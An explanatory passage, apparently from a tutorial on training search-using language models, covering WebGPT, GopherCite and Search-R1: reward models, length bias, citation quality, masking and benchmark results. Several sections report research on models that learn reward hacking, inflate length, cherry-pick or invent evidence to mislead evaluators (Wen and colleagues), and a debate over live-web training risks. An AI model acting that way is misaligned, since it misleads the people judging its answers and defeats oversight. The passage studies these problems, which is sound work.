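
In this invented case, the fourth attempt makes things worse, because the original model's favourite is only the validation model's second choice.

For the real cloned model, the estimates closely matched human preferences for up to 64 attempts. The researchers found the validation model less trustworthy for PPO-trained policies. They also expected it to become too optimistic for large enough $n$, because the selected answers would eventually be ones that it overrated too.

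### Rewarding length

A validation reward model cannot reveal a bias in the labels, because it learns the same bias as the reward model used for training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards longer answers in the comparisons that OpenAI had released from WebGPT. They trained a reward model on this data, then used that model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and the average reward rose by 0.82 points. When they compared rewards within groups of answers of similar length, the average gain was only 0.02 points, so about 98% of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

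Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model did not help (48%), so the length reward must have changed more than length. They suggest that the KL penalty blocked repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

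The experiment shows that a policy can get a higher reward from this data without finding better evidence. It does not establish that WebGPT's own gains came from length, because the experiment's reward model was much smaller than WebGPT's largest and chose the answer people preferred only 61.5% of the time. The simulated judges may also have had a length bias.

### GopherCite

GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022 from its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher, also used human preferences to improve answers with sources. The model writes many candidate answers, each based on one of the top Google results for the user's question, and the reward model picks the best one. Each candidate has a claim, a page title and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only text that occurs in the page, so quotations are always verbatim. Without this restriction, the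 model quoted verbatim about 75% of the time.

Menick and colleagues had Gopher write tens of thousands of answers from a few examples in its prompt, rather than collecting demonstrations. For supervised training, they used about 5,000 of these answers that raters considered good. They then collected 33,242 rated pairs of answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on them. They used this model for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle several times with new ratings.

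An answer counted as plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that has them there. A web page supported this word for word, but raters marked the answer as implausible because it didn't explain why.

The main results give the share of answers that were both supported and plausible, on selected questions from *Natural Questions* and ELI5:

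| Method | *Natural Questions* | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

As with WebGPT, choosing among many answers (best-of-n) helped more than reinforcement learning did. Whether reinforcement learning helps on top of best-of-n is less clear, because adding it gave better results on one question set and worse results on the other. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the margin of error was six to eight points either way. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, and that it favoured ELI5 because more of the training questions came from ELI5.

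On *Natural Questions*, 83.5% of the human reference answers were supported and plausible, and the best system came close to that rate. On ELI5, raters preferred the best system's answer to the top Reddit answer 42.9% of the time. This figure is not comparable to WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and such answers tend to be better than average.

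GopherCite can also answer "I don't know", which it does when the reward model's score for the best candidate falls below a threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on *Natural Questions* and 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was a better guide to when to decline than the probability the language model gave its own answer. Scores for different questions need not be comparable, so a single threshold would not necessarily work for all of them. It may have helped that the reward model was also trained to predict whether an answer is supported and plausible, a task that grades each answer on its own. The threshold is separate from the policy, so operators can change it without retraining, whereas later researchers trained search agents themselves to abstain.

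### Supported answers that are false

When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% true and informative, compared with 21.2% for Gopher without retrieval. The share of answers that were true, informative or not, fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, because GopherCite rarely gave the kind of evasive answers that had counted as true for Gopher.

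Some of GopherCite's false answers came with accurate quotations. One answer was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with a quotation from a page about the company's slogan. Another was that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, with a quotation from a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest they knew these claims were not literally true but still accepted the quotations as support. Clearer instructions could prevent some of these errors.

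Some failures come from the requirement to quote. The correct answer to the Red Bull question is that it does not give you wings, but few web pages say so. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because many pages debunk it. Negative claims are especially hard to support. To back up the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to quote the occupations of all of them. A system can also easily find quotes to support a false claim that many sites repeat.

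WebGPT did better than its base model on TruthfulQA, but GopherCite did not. This may be partly because they treated sources differently, although they also used different base models and grading procedures. WebGPT's contractors rated how trustworthy each reference was. GopherCite's raters saw the page title and quotation but not the web address, and the system used whatever pages Google returned. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sites would make the sources reliable, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic.

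### Evidence chosen to persuade

A model can mislead by quoting a reliable source while leaving out the evidence against it, and WebGPT's reward did not discourage this. Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of this cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

The WebGPT researchers tested this tendency with 60 questions about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Each topic had a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version, such as "Could chemtrails really be harmful?", "What are chemtrails?" and "Why does the government spray chemtrails?" They marked an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. However, the wording had no clear effect on whether WebGPT endorsed or rejected the false belief. All three versions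 of the model rejected it more often than they endorsed it, and larger versions did so more consistently.

Nakano and colleagues tested only 20 questions per wording and call the evidence suggestive. In its announcement, OpenAI says more firmly that the model tends to reinforce users' existing beliefs. The experiment did not include a cloned model without best-of-n, so it cannot show whether the reward model caused the problem. GPT-3 may already have tended to accept a question's assumptions, and a loaded search query tends to find pages that share its assumptions.

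Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that training on human approval can have this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model long passages and questions with two possible answers, and had it choose one answer and argue for it. They then trained the model with PPO, using one of two reward models based on human judgements. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right.

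Training increased the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with the other, but accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that favoured the wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from PPO.

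WebGPT's set-up differs from Wen and colleagues' in some ways. Its browser rejects invented quotations, and its labellers spent about ten minutes on each comparison. But checking that quotations are verbatim doesn't stop the model from quoting selectively. WebGPT's labellers also saw only the extracts the model had chosen, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the whole passage.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined which citations people find persuasive. It collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI systems with web search on their own questions. Users tended to prefer answers that cited more sources. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with user preference almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones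 (0.285). Users also tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues think the Wikipedia result may be because its articles are often too broad or out of date for the question, so it does not necessarily mean that users prefer less reliable sources.

Experts appear to be harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices by researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and could open the sources. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but slightly disliked more citations in total. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. These findings may conflict less with those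 of Miroyan and colleagues than they seem to, since that study counted cited sources without separating variety from repetition. Both studies report correlations, so neither proves that citations caused the preferences.

Replacing human judges with language models does not remove the problem. Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges, none of which could open the sources. Putting wrong years in the reference list or scrambling its titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Pairing the titles with the wrong web addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. This is a concern for later systems, which use a model's judgement to reward citations.

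Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both propose debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. One model looks for evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it, so a judge sees what a one-sided answer would leave out. Debate could also help with negative claims. If an opponent with every incentive to find a US president who was an AI researcher fails to name one, the judge has some reason to believe that there was none. Debate would not be enough to establish what percentage of Wikipedia's plant articles contain a certain word. Neither team tested debate on its system, and Wen et al. note that most work on helping human evaluators has not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

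### Should training have involved the live web?

WebGPT searched the real web even during training, so any harmful action it discovered could have had real effects before anyone reviewed it. WebGPT's browser could not fill in forms, but OpenAI acknowledged that even following existing links can have side effects. On some badly designed sites, for example, opening a link can delete a file. The company said it was working on internal safeguards for stronger models. Nakano and colleagues suggested tripwire tests, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave so that developers can catch the behaviour early.

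The project led to a public argument among AI safety researchers about whether it counted as safety work. Critics considered reinforcement learning on the open internet one of the worst directions the field could take. They argued that it rewards models for acting independently in an environment where mistakes can be permanent and supervision is difficult. They accepted that GPT-3 posed little danger, but expected the work to make AI more profitable and encourage others to train more capable models in the same way.

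Defenders replied that the main danger comes from making models more intelligent, and that cutting off web access would add little protection because a model that could cause a catastrophe with a browser could probably cause one without it. They also thought that if a successor to WebGPT were caught gaming its reward, the field would learn a lot and little harm would be done. Hilton, who led the project, said its purpose was to explore truthfulness and ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to check. In the essay on truthful language models, Hilton wrote that the concern was worth taking seriously but the case for it was weak, since restrictions would have to be very heavy to make models much safer and would hold back research. Hilton did think that training models on tasks that require them to change things in the real world would cross a clear line, and wanted developers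 to think carefully before doing so.

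## How does Search-R1 train a model to search while it reasons?

WebGPT's reward depended on thousands of hours of human work. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a way to train long reasoning without any human ratings, using automatic checks of the final answer as the reward. In March, Jin and colleagues added a search engine to the same kind of training loop in *Search-R1*.

### Reasoning trained by checking answers

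DeepSeek started with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. It gave the model no worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

The reward gave equal weight to two rules. One checked accuracy, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program on test cases. The other checked format, by requiring the model to put its reasoning between two tags (short markers for the start and end of a passage), but neither rule graded the reasoning itself.

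During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it more often reexamined earlier steps or tried another approach. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek didn't use a neural reward model on these problems because reinforcement learning at large scale tends to find ways to exploit such a model, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models later to make the finished DeepSeek-R1 helpful and harmless, since no simple rule can check those qualities. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

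A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought the method might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models. However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could use only the knowledge stored in its parameters. That is often enough to solve an equation through careful reasoning, but not to supply a fact the model never learned, such as a singer's birthplace.

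### One rollout, step by step

Search-R1 puts every question into the same short template, which instructs the model to reason between thinking tags each time it gets new information. If the model lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between search tags, and the results appear between information tags. When it needs no more information, it gives the answer between answer tags, without a detailed explanation.

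Jin and colleagues limited the template to specifying the format so that they could observe which strategies the model learned from the reward. The template does not tell the model to break the question into parts, check its work or search at all.

The rollout then proceeds as follows:

1. The model generates text until it writes a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the marker that ends a text.
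2. If it has written a query between search tags, the software sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the text, between information tags.
3. If it has written an answer between answer tags, the rollout ends.
4. If it has done neither, the software adds the message "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
5. Unless the rollout has ended, the software counts one action and returns to the first step. After four actions, it stops the rollout even if there is no answer.

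The answer also needs one of the four actions, so a successful rollout can contain at most three searches, and each invalid action reduces that maximum by one. According to the template, which does not mention the limit, the model can search as many times as it wants. WebGPT's browser, by contrast, showed the model how many actions remained. A Search-R1 model that uses all four actions to search gets no reward, so it can learn about the limit only from failed rollouts.

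The rollout is a single growing text. When the model writes its third query, it can still read its first thoughts and all the passages it has retrieved, so it does not need a command for saving quotes. But long searches fill up the model's input. Jin and colleagues limit the whole sequence to 4,096 tokens, a response to 500, and retrieved content to 500.

### The objective with a search engine in it

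Search-R1 maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})}\Big]$$

The average is over the training questions $x$ and the complete rollouts $y$ produced for them, and $r$ is the reward. The only new symbol is $\mathcal{R}$, the search engine, which is included because the policy no longer produces all of $y$.

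To see what this changes, divide the rollout into the stretches that the model wrote, $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and the passages that came back after each query, $d_1, d_2, \dots$. The probability of the rollout is then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R}) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_{<k}, d_{<k})\; P_{\mathcal{R}}(d_k \mid w_k)$$

where $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the probability that the engine returns those passages for that query. (No passages follow the last stretch, which contains the answer.) The search engine's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ vanishes from the policy gradient, as any environment's response does.

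It also vanishes from the KL penalty. The engine would return the same passages for the same query whichever model had written it, so $P_{\mathcal{R}}$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})} = \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_{<k}, d_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_k \mid x, w_{<k}, d_{<k})}$$

Both parts of the objective therefore need probabilities only for the tokens that the model wrote.

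### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

Standard PPO and GRPO software computes the loss over every token in the rollout. Without a correction, it would treat a passage retrieved from Wikipedia as if the model had generated it.

Jin and colleagues warn that this can cause "unintended learning dynamics", some of which are fairly easy to predict. After a successful rollout, the update would make all the retrieved text more likely, even irrelevant passages. The model would practice writing encyclopedia text and might start to invent passages instead of searching for them. After a failed rollout, the update would make retrieved passages less likely, even accurate and well-written ones, and neither change would improve the model's queries.

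The amount of retrieved text makes this worse. Suppose a rollout contains 120 tokens from the model and 900 from the search engine. About 88% of the terms in the loss would come from text the model did not write, and the few tokens in its queries would have little weight.

Retrieved-token masking removes those terms. Each token $y_t$ gets a label $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the search engine. The PPO objective becomes

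$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Bigg]$$

As before, $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A_t$ is its advantage. The sum skips the retrieved tokens, and the fraction in front divides the sum by the number of remaining tokens. In the example, the loss is an average over 120 terms instead of 1,020.

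Masked tokens remain part of the model's input, so when an update makes a good second query more likely, it makes that query more likely given the passages that came before it. The model therefore learns to use search results without being trained to predict them.

For GRPO, the objective averages over the $G$ rollouts for a question and includes the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_{i,t})} \sum_{t:\, I(y_{i,t})=1} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat A_{i,t},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\Bigg]$$

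Jin and colleagues apply the mask to this KL term as well. The derivation above explains why it belongs there, and the way that GRPO usually estimates the divergence provides a practical reason. For a single token, the estimate given in *DeepSeek-R1* is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models agree and positive when they do not. On average it equals the true divergence, but only for tokens sampled from the policy. If the policy gives one of its own tokens twice the probability that the reference model does, the estimate is about 0.19. Suppose a retrieved passage contains a rare name, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.01 and the policy 0.001. That one token would add 6.7, although it has no bearing on how the policy searches or answers. Training would then work partly to keep the model's predictions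 of Wikipedia text unchanged.

When Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the mask, it scored considerably lower.

### What earns the reward

The software extracts the text between the answer tags and compares it with the reference answer:

$$r(x,y) = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

Nothing else in the rollout affects this reward.

DeepSeek had rewarded correct formatting separately, but Jin and colleagues did not, because their trained model already followed the format well. Exact match also encourages correct formatting indirectly, since a query with the wrong search tags never reaches the search engine, and without answer tags there is no answer to compare. Like DeepSeek, they avoided a neural reward model, partly because retraining one takes extra computation. They also mention that language models are sensitive to the particular form of the reward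 in large-scale reinforcement learning.

They left more complex format rewards for later work, which appeared in May. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tried the following rule, where $\lambda_f$ sets the value of correct formatting:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | $1-\lambda_f$ |
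| Wrong answer | $\lambda_f$ | 0 |

For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\lambda_f$ was 0.4, so a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.4 and a right answer in the wrong format earned 0.6. The format reward mainly helped base models, which are worse at following instructions about how to call the search engine. If $\lambda_f$ is too large, the model can learn to produce correctly formatted rollouts at the expense of correct answers.

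### The singer behind Curious

One question in the Search-R1 paper asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. Jin and colleagues first gave it to a model they had trained with reinforcement learning but no search engine. The model reasoned that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

A 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model found the right answer with three searches. The table lists the parts of its rollout in order and shows which ones count towards the loss.

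| Part of the rollout | Source | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about what it needs to find, then the query "Curious fragrance information" | Model | Yes |
| Passages, including one that identifies Curious as a Britney Spears fragrance | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning that it now needs Spears's place of birth, then the query "Britney Spears birthplace" | Model | Yes |
| Passages, including one that gives McComb, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
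| Reasoning that it needs to find out which city and state that is, then the query "McComb, Mississippi location" | Model | Yes |
| Passages, including one that describes McComb as a city in Pike County, Mississippi | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning that it has what it needs, then the answer "McComb, Mississippi" | Model | Yes |

The original question does not mention Spears, so the model could write the second query only after it read the first results. It used all four actions, so another search would have left none for the answer.

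The answer matches the reference, so the rollout earns a reward of 1, which arrives at the very end. PPO then has to turn this single number into an advantage for every token that the model wrote. Jin and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a method that combines the rewards with the value function's predictions. It has two settings. The first, $\gamma$, determines how much a reward shrinks with distance. The second, $\lambda$, determines how far the method relies on what actually happened later in the rollout instead of on the value function's later predictions. Jin and colleagues set both to 1. If the KL penalty is left aside, the advantage is then simply

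$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the reward that the value function expected at that point.

With $\gamma = 1$, the first query receives the full reward, however much text lies between it and the answer. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrived 1,000 tokens later would count for only about 0.00004.

The value function still lets PPO credit the three queries differently. As an invented example, suppose it predicts a reward of 0.3 before the first query, 0.5 once the model has read about Spears, and 0.9 once the birthplace is in the text. The advantage is then 0.7 for the tokens of the first query, 0.5 for those of the second, and 0.1 for those of the third. The third query gets little credit because the model already had the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this query as a check on the conclusion. The reward does not distinguish a useful check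 from a wasted search, and neither lowers the reward as long as an action remains for the answer.

GRPO has no value function, so it would give all three queries the same advantage.

Failed rollouts can also penalise good queries. If the model had misread the last passage and answered "Pike County", the reward would have been 0. With the same invented predictions, the first query would have had an advantage of −0.3, even though it was just as useful.

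### Models, documents and hardware

Jin and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and further tests on the 14-billion-parameter version. They trained both base models and "instruct" models, which have had extra training in following instructions. The questions came from the combined training sets of *Natural Questions* and HotpotQA, so the models practised on both single-fact and multi-hop questions.

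The search engine used a retriever called E5 to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. E5 compares vectors, as the retriever in RAG does. Training on a stored copy avoids the side effects that critics of WebGPT worried about, since the model never accesses a live website. But the model gets no practice with advertising, spam or pages that contradict each other for commercial reasons.

Each run lasted 500 steps on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. With a batch size of 512, a PPO run covered about 256,000 rollouts.

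The clipping range $\epsilon$ was 0.2, and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001. Nakano and colleagues used a coefficient twenty times larger, but the two values are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales. The value network's learning rate was ten times the policy's. For GRPO, the model made five attempts at each question. Jin and colleagues used PPO by default because GRPO, although it learned faster, sometimes collapsed after many steps. They saved each model every 100 steps and went back to the last stable version if training diverged.

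### Two other reward rules from the same month

A model trained only on exact match has to discover that searching helps. If it rarely searches at first, there are few successful searches to reinforce. R1-Searcher, another system from March 2025, addresses this by training in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for retrieving, whether or not its final answer is right, so it quickly learns to use the search engine. The second stage adds a reward for the answer, which teaches the model which searches are useful. The first stage alone would encourage pointless searches.

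Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, kept a single stage but gave partial credit. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using GRPO and 19,938 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue. Their search engine also used E5 and Wikipedia from 2018, but returned five passages per query. Like Search-R1, their system masks retrieved text in the loss, to keep the policy from becoming biased towards it. The model puts its final answer in a box, in the notation that mathematicians use for typesetting, and the reward is

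$$r = \begin{cases} F_1(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}) & \text{if } F_1 \neq 0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the format is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

The $F_1$ score measures how many words two answers share. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall $Q$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer:

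$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Applied to the question about Curious, the two rules would give these rewards:

| Final answer | Search-R1 | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.5 |
| Houston, in the correct format | 0 | 0.1 |
| Houston, in an incorrect format | 0 | 0 |

ReSearch's rule gives partial credit to "McComb", which is nearly right, but it also gives half credit to the wrong city in the right state. In an extreme case, a 40-word answer that contained only one of the two reference words would score about 0.05, less than a well-formatted answer with no correct words.

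Partial credit is useful in GRPO because a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal. Suppose all five answers to a hard question are completely wrong, but one is in the correct format. Under exact match, all five rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under ReSearch's rule, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the well-formatted rollout has an advantage of +2.0, the same as if it had been the only correct answer and earned a reward of 1. This makes the small format reward a strong signal early in training, when most answers are wrong. It matters much less once some answers in a group are right.

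### WebGPT and Search-R1 compared

WebGPT needed demonstrations because Nakano and colleagues invented a browser language that GPT-3 had never seen. Search-R1 has only two actions, searching and answering, and the template explains both in a few sentences. A model that can roughly follow these instructions will sometimes produce valid rollouts, and reinforcement learning can start from those.

Search-R1's automatic reward still depends on human work. People had written or marked the reference answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA years earlier, and Jin and colleagues could reuse those answers for any number of rollouts. WebGPT's reward model was instead trained on human comparisons of specific models' answers, so it could become less reliable as the policy changed.

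Search-R1's check requires short answers, which make the system less useful to a reader. It gives a name, a date or a place, whereas WebGPT writes an explanation with numbered references. Anyone who wants to know where Search-R1's answer came from has to read the rollout.

| | WebGPT | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, open links, scroll, find text, quote, go back, stop; up to 100 browsing actions | Search or answer; up to four actions |
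| Source of documents | Live web through Bing | Stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018 |
| Memory | A new summary at each step, with the saved quotes and a list of past actions | The whole rollout, including all reasoning and retrieved passages |
| Answer | Several sentences with references | A few words |
| Reward | Score from a model of human preferences, with a KL penalty | Exact match with a reference answer, with a KL penalty |
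| Training data | 6,209 demonstrations, 21,548 comparisons, and further questions for PPO | Existing questions with short reference answers; no demonstrations or comparisons |

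## How large were Search-R1's gains, and what produced them?

The best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model gave exactly the right answer 43.1% of the time, averaged over seven question sets (an exact match, or EM, score of 0.431). A model of the same size with ordinary RAG scored 30.4%. Jin and colleagues used the same search set-up for every method that retrieved, so the gap does not come from better documents.

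| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| RAG | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Search-o1 (searching by prompt, without training) | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1, base model | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

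The paper puts the gain over RAG at 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. These are relative gains:

$$\frac{0.431-0.304}{0.304} \approx 0.418 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.325-0.270}{0.270} \approx 0.204$$

Each figure is for the better model at that size, the base model at 7B and the instruct model at 3B. The other two models gained 27% and 12%.

The Search-R1 paper's abstract reports a 24% gain for the 7B model, which matches a comparison with a stronger baseline, rejection sampling. In this baseline, the model writes rollouts with the search engine and is then trained, with supervised learning, on the ones that end in a correct answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, quote the baseline's score from the Search-R1 paper as 0.348, and Search-R1's 0.431 is 24% higher. This comparison is probably the fairest measure of what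 reinforcement learning added, since both methods let the model practise searching and learn from its own successes.

Search and reinforcement learning each helped separately. Compared with answering directly, RAG added 0.123 to the 7B score and reinforcement learning without search added 0.095. Search-R1 added 0.250, slightly more than the two combined. (This is only a rough breakdown, because the direct and RAG scores come from instruct models and the other two from base models.)

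The 7B model improved most on multi-hop questions, where a single search is least likely to be enough. It averaged 0.361 on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 0.200 for RAG. On the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, it averaged 0.525, compared with 0.442 for RAG. The 3B base model did not show this pattern, and its multi-hop average rose only from 0.152 to 0.174. Deng and colleagues observed that this model tends to search only once.

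With a 14B-parameter model, Search-R1 scored 70% higher than RAG, but RAG was no longer a strong baseline at that size. Reinforcement learning without search outscored RAG, reaching 0.357, probably because a larger model stores more facts. Search-R1 scored 34% higher than reinforcement learning without search.

Small differences in these averages mean little, because Bamboogle counts for a seventh of the average but has only 125 questions. Sampling error alone could move a Bamboogle score by about nine points either way.

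### Masking, algorithm, passages and group size

Jin and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. These are the scores for the 7B base model:

| Version | Average EM |
|---|---|
| PPO, retrieved text masked, three passages per search | 0.431 |
| The same without the mask | 0.343 |
| The same with one passage | 0.375 |
| The same with five passages | 0.400 |
| GRPO, five rollouts per question | 0.350 |
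| GRPO, three rollouts per question | 0.363 |
| GRPO, one rollout per question | 0.410 |

Leaving retrieved text out of the loss raised the score by 0.088, about as much as Search-R1's lead over rejection sampling. For the 3B base model, the gain was 0.041.

Jin and colleagues describe the final performance of PPO and GRPO as comparable, but PPO scored 0.081 higher with the 7B base model. GRPO scored about 0.01 higher with the 7B instruct model and both 3B models. The large gap may be due more to stability than to how well each algorithm learns, because when a GRPO run collapsed, its score came from the last good checkpoint, after less training.

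With five passages per search, the model learned fastest during the first 200 steps, but its reward then became unstable and declined. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage too often misses the evidence, while five bring in irrelevant text that may train the model to rely less on its search results. Five passages did worse than three mainly on multi-hop questions, and did as well on *Natural Questions*.

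The group-size result is surprising because a larger group should give GRPO a more accurate baseline. Runs with larger groups learned faster and reached higher training rewards, but they also collapsed more readily and did worse on unfamiliar question sets. With only one rollout per group, there is no group average to subtract, so GRPO becomes REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. If the raw reward replaces the advantage, a correct rollout counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so training reinforces successes and ignores failures. With a larger group, training also makes failed rollouts less likely, and later work on collapse found that lowering their probability can do a lot of harm.

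### Formatting, base models and search engines

In their follow-up study of May 2025, Jin and colleagues found that the format reward raised the average score in 8 of 12 combinations of model and algorithm. The 3B base model with PPO gained the most. Its average rose from 0.303 to 0.389, and its Bamboogle score from 0.088 to 0.323. Under the original reward, this model had apparently had trouble with the mechanics of repeated searching.

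The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the format reward a little. The researchers tried four sizes of format reward for each model and kept the best. The scores without the format reward match those in the original paper to the third decimal, which suggests they were reused, and the original GRPO runs used twice the learning rate of the new ones. Some of GRPO's improvement may therefore come from slower, steadier updates.

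Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found another sign that formatting matters. They trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with a reward like Search-R1's. It averaged 49.5% on five question sets when it wrote searches in a format it knew from earlier training, and 42.4% when it used Search-R1's tags.

The follow-up study also tested a reward for retrieval. If the answer was wrong but the correct answer appeared in the retrieved passages, the rollout earned an extra 0.1. This lowered the average in three of four settings and raised it by 0.003 in the other. Jin and colleagues think the outcome reward already trains the model to write good queries, since a search that finds the evidence makes a correct answer more likely.

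A model with more training in reasoning was a worse starting point for Search-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO, compared with 0.434 and 0.420 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 base model. The reasoning model was poor at following the instructions for calling the search engine, so early in training it rarely searched and had few successful searches to learn from.

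The quality of the search engine during training mattered at least as much as any of these choices. Jin and colleagues trained and tested the 7B base model with four engines:

| Search engine | Average EM | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.241 | Stop searching |
| BM25, which matches words | 0.352 | Search more and more often |
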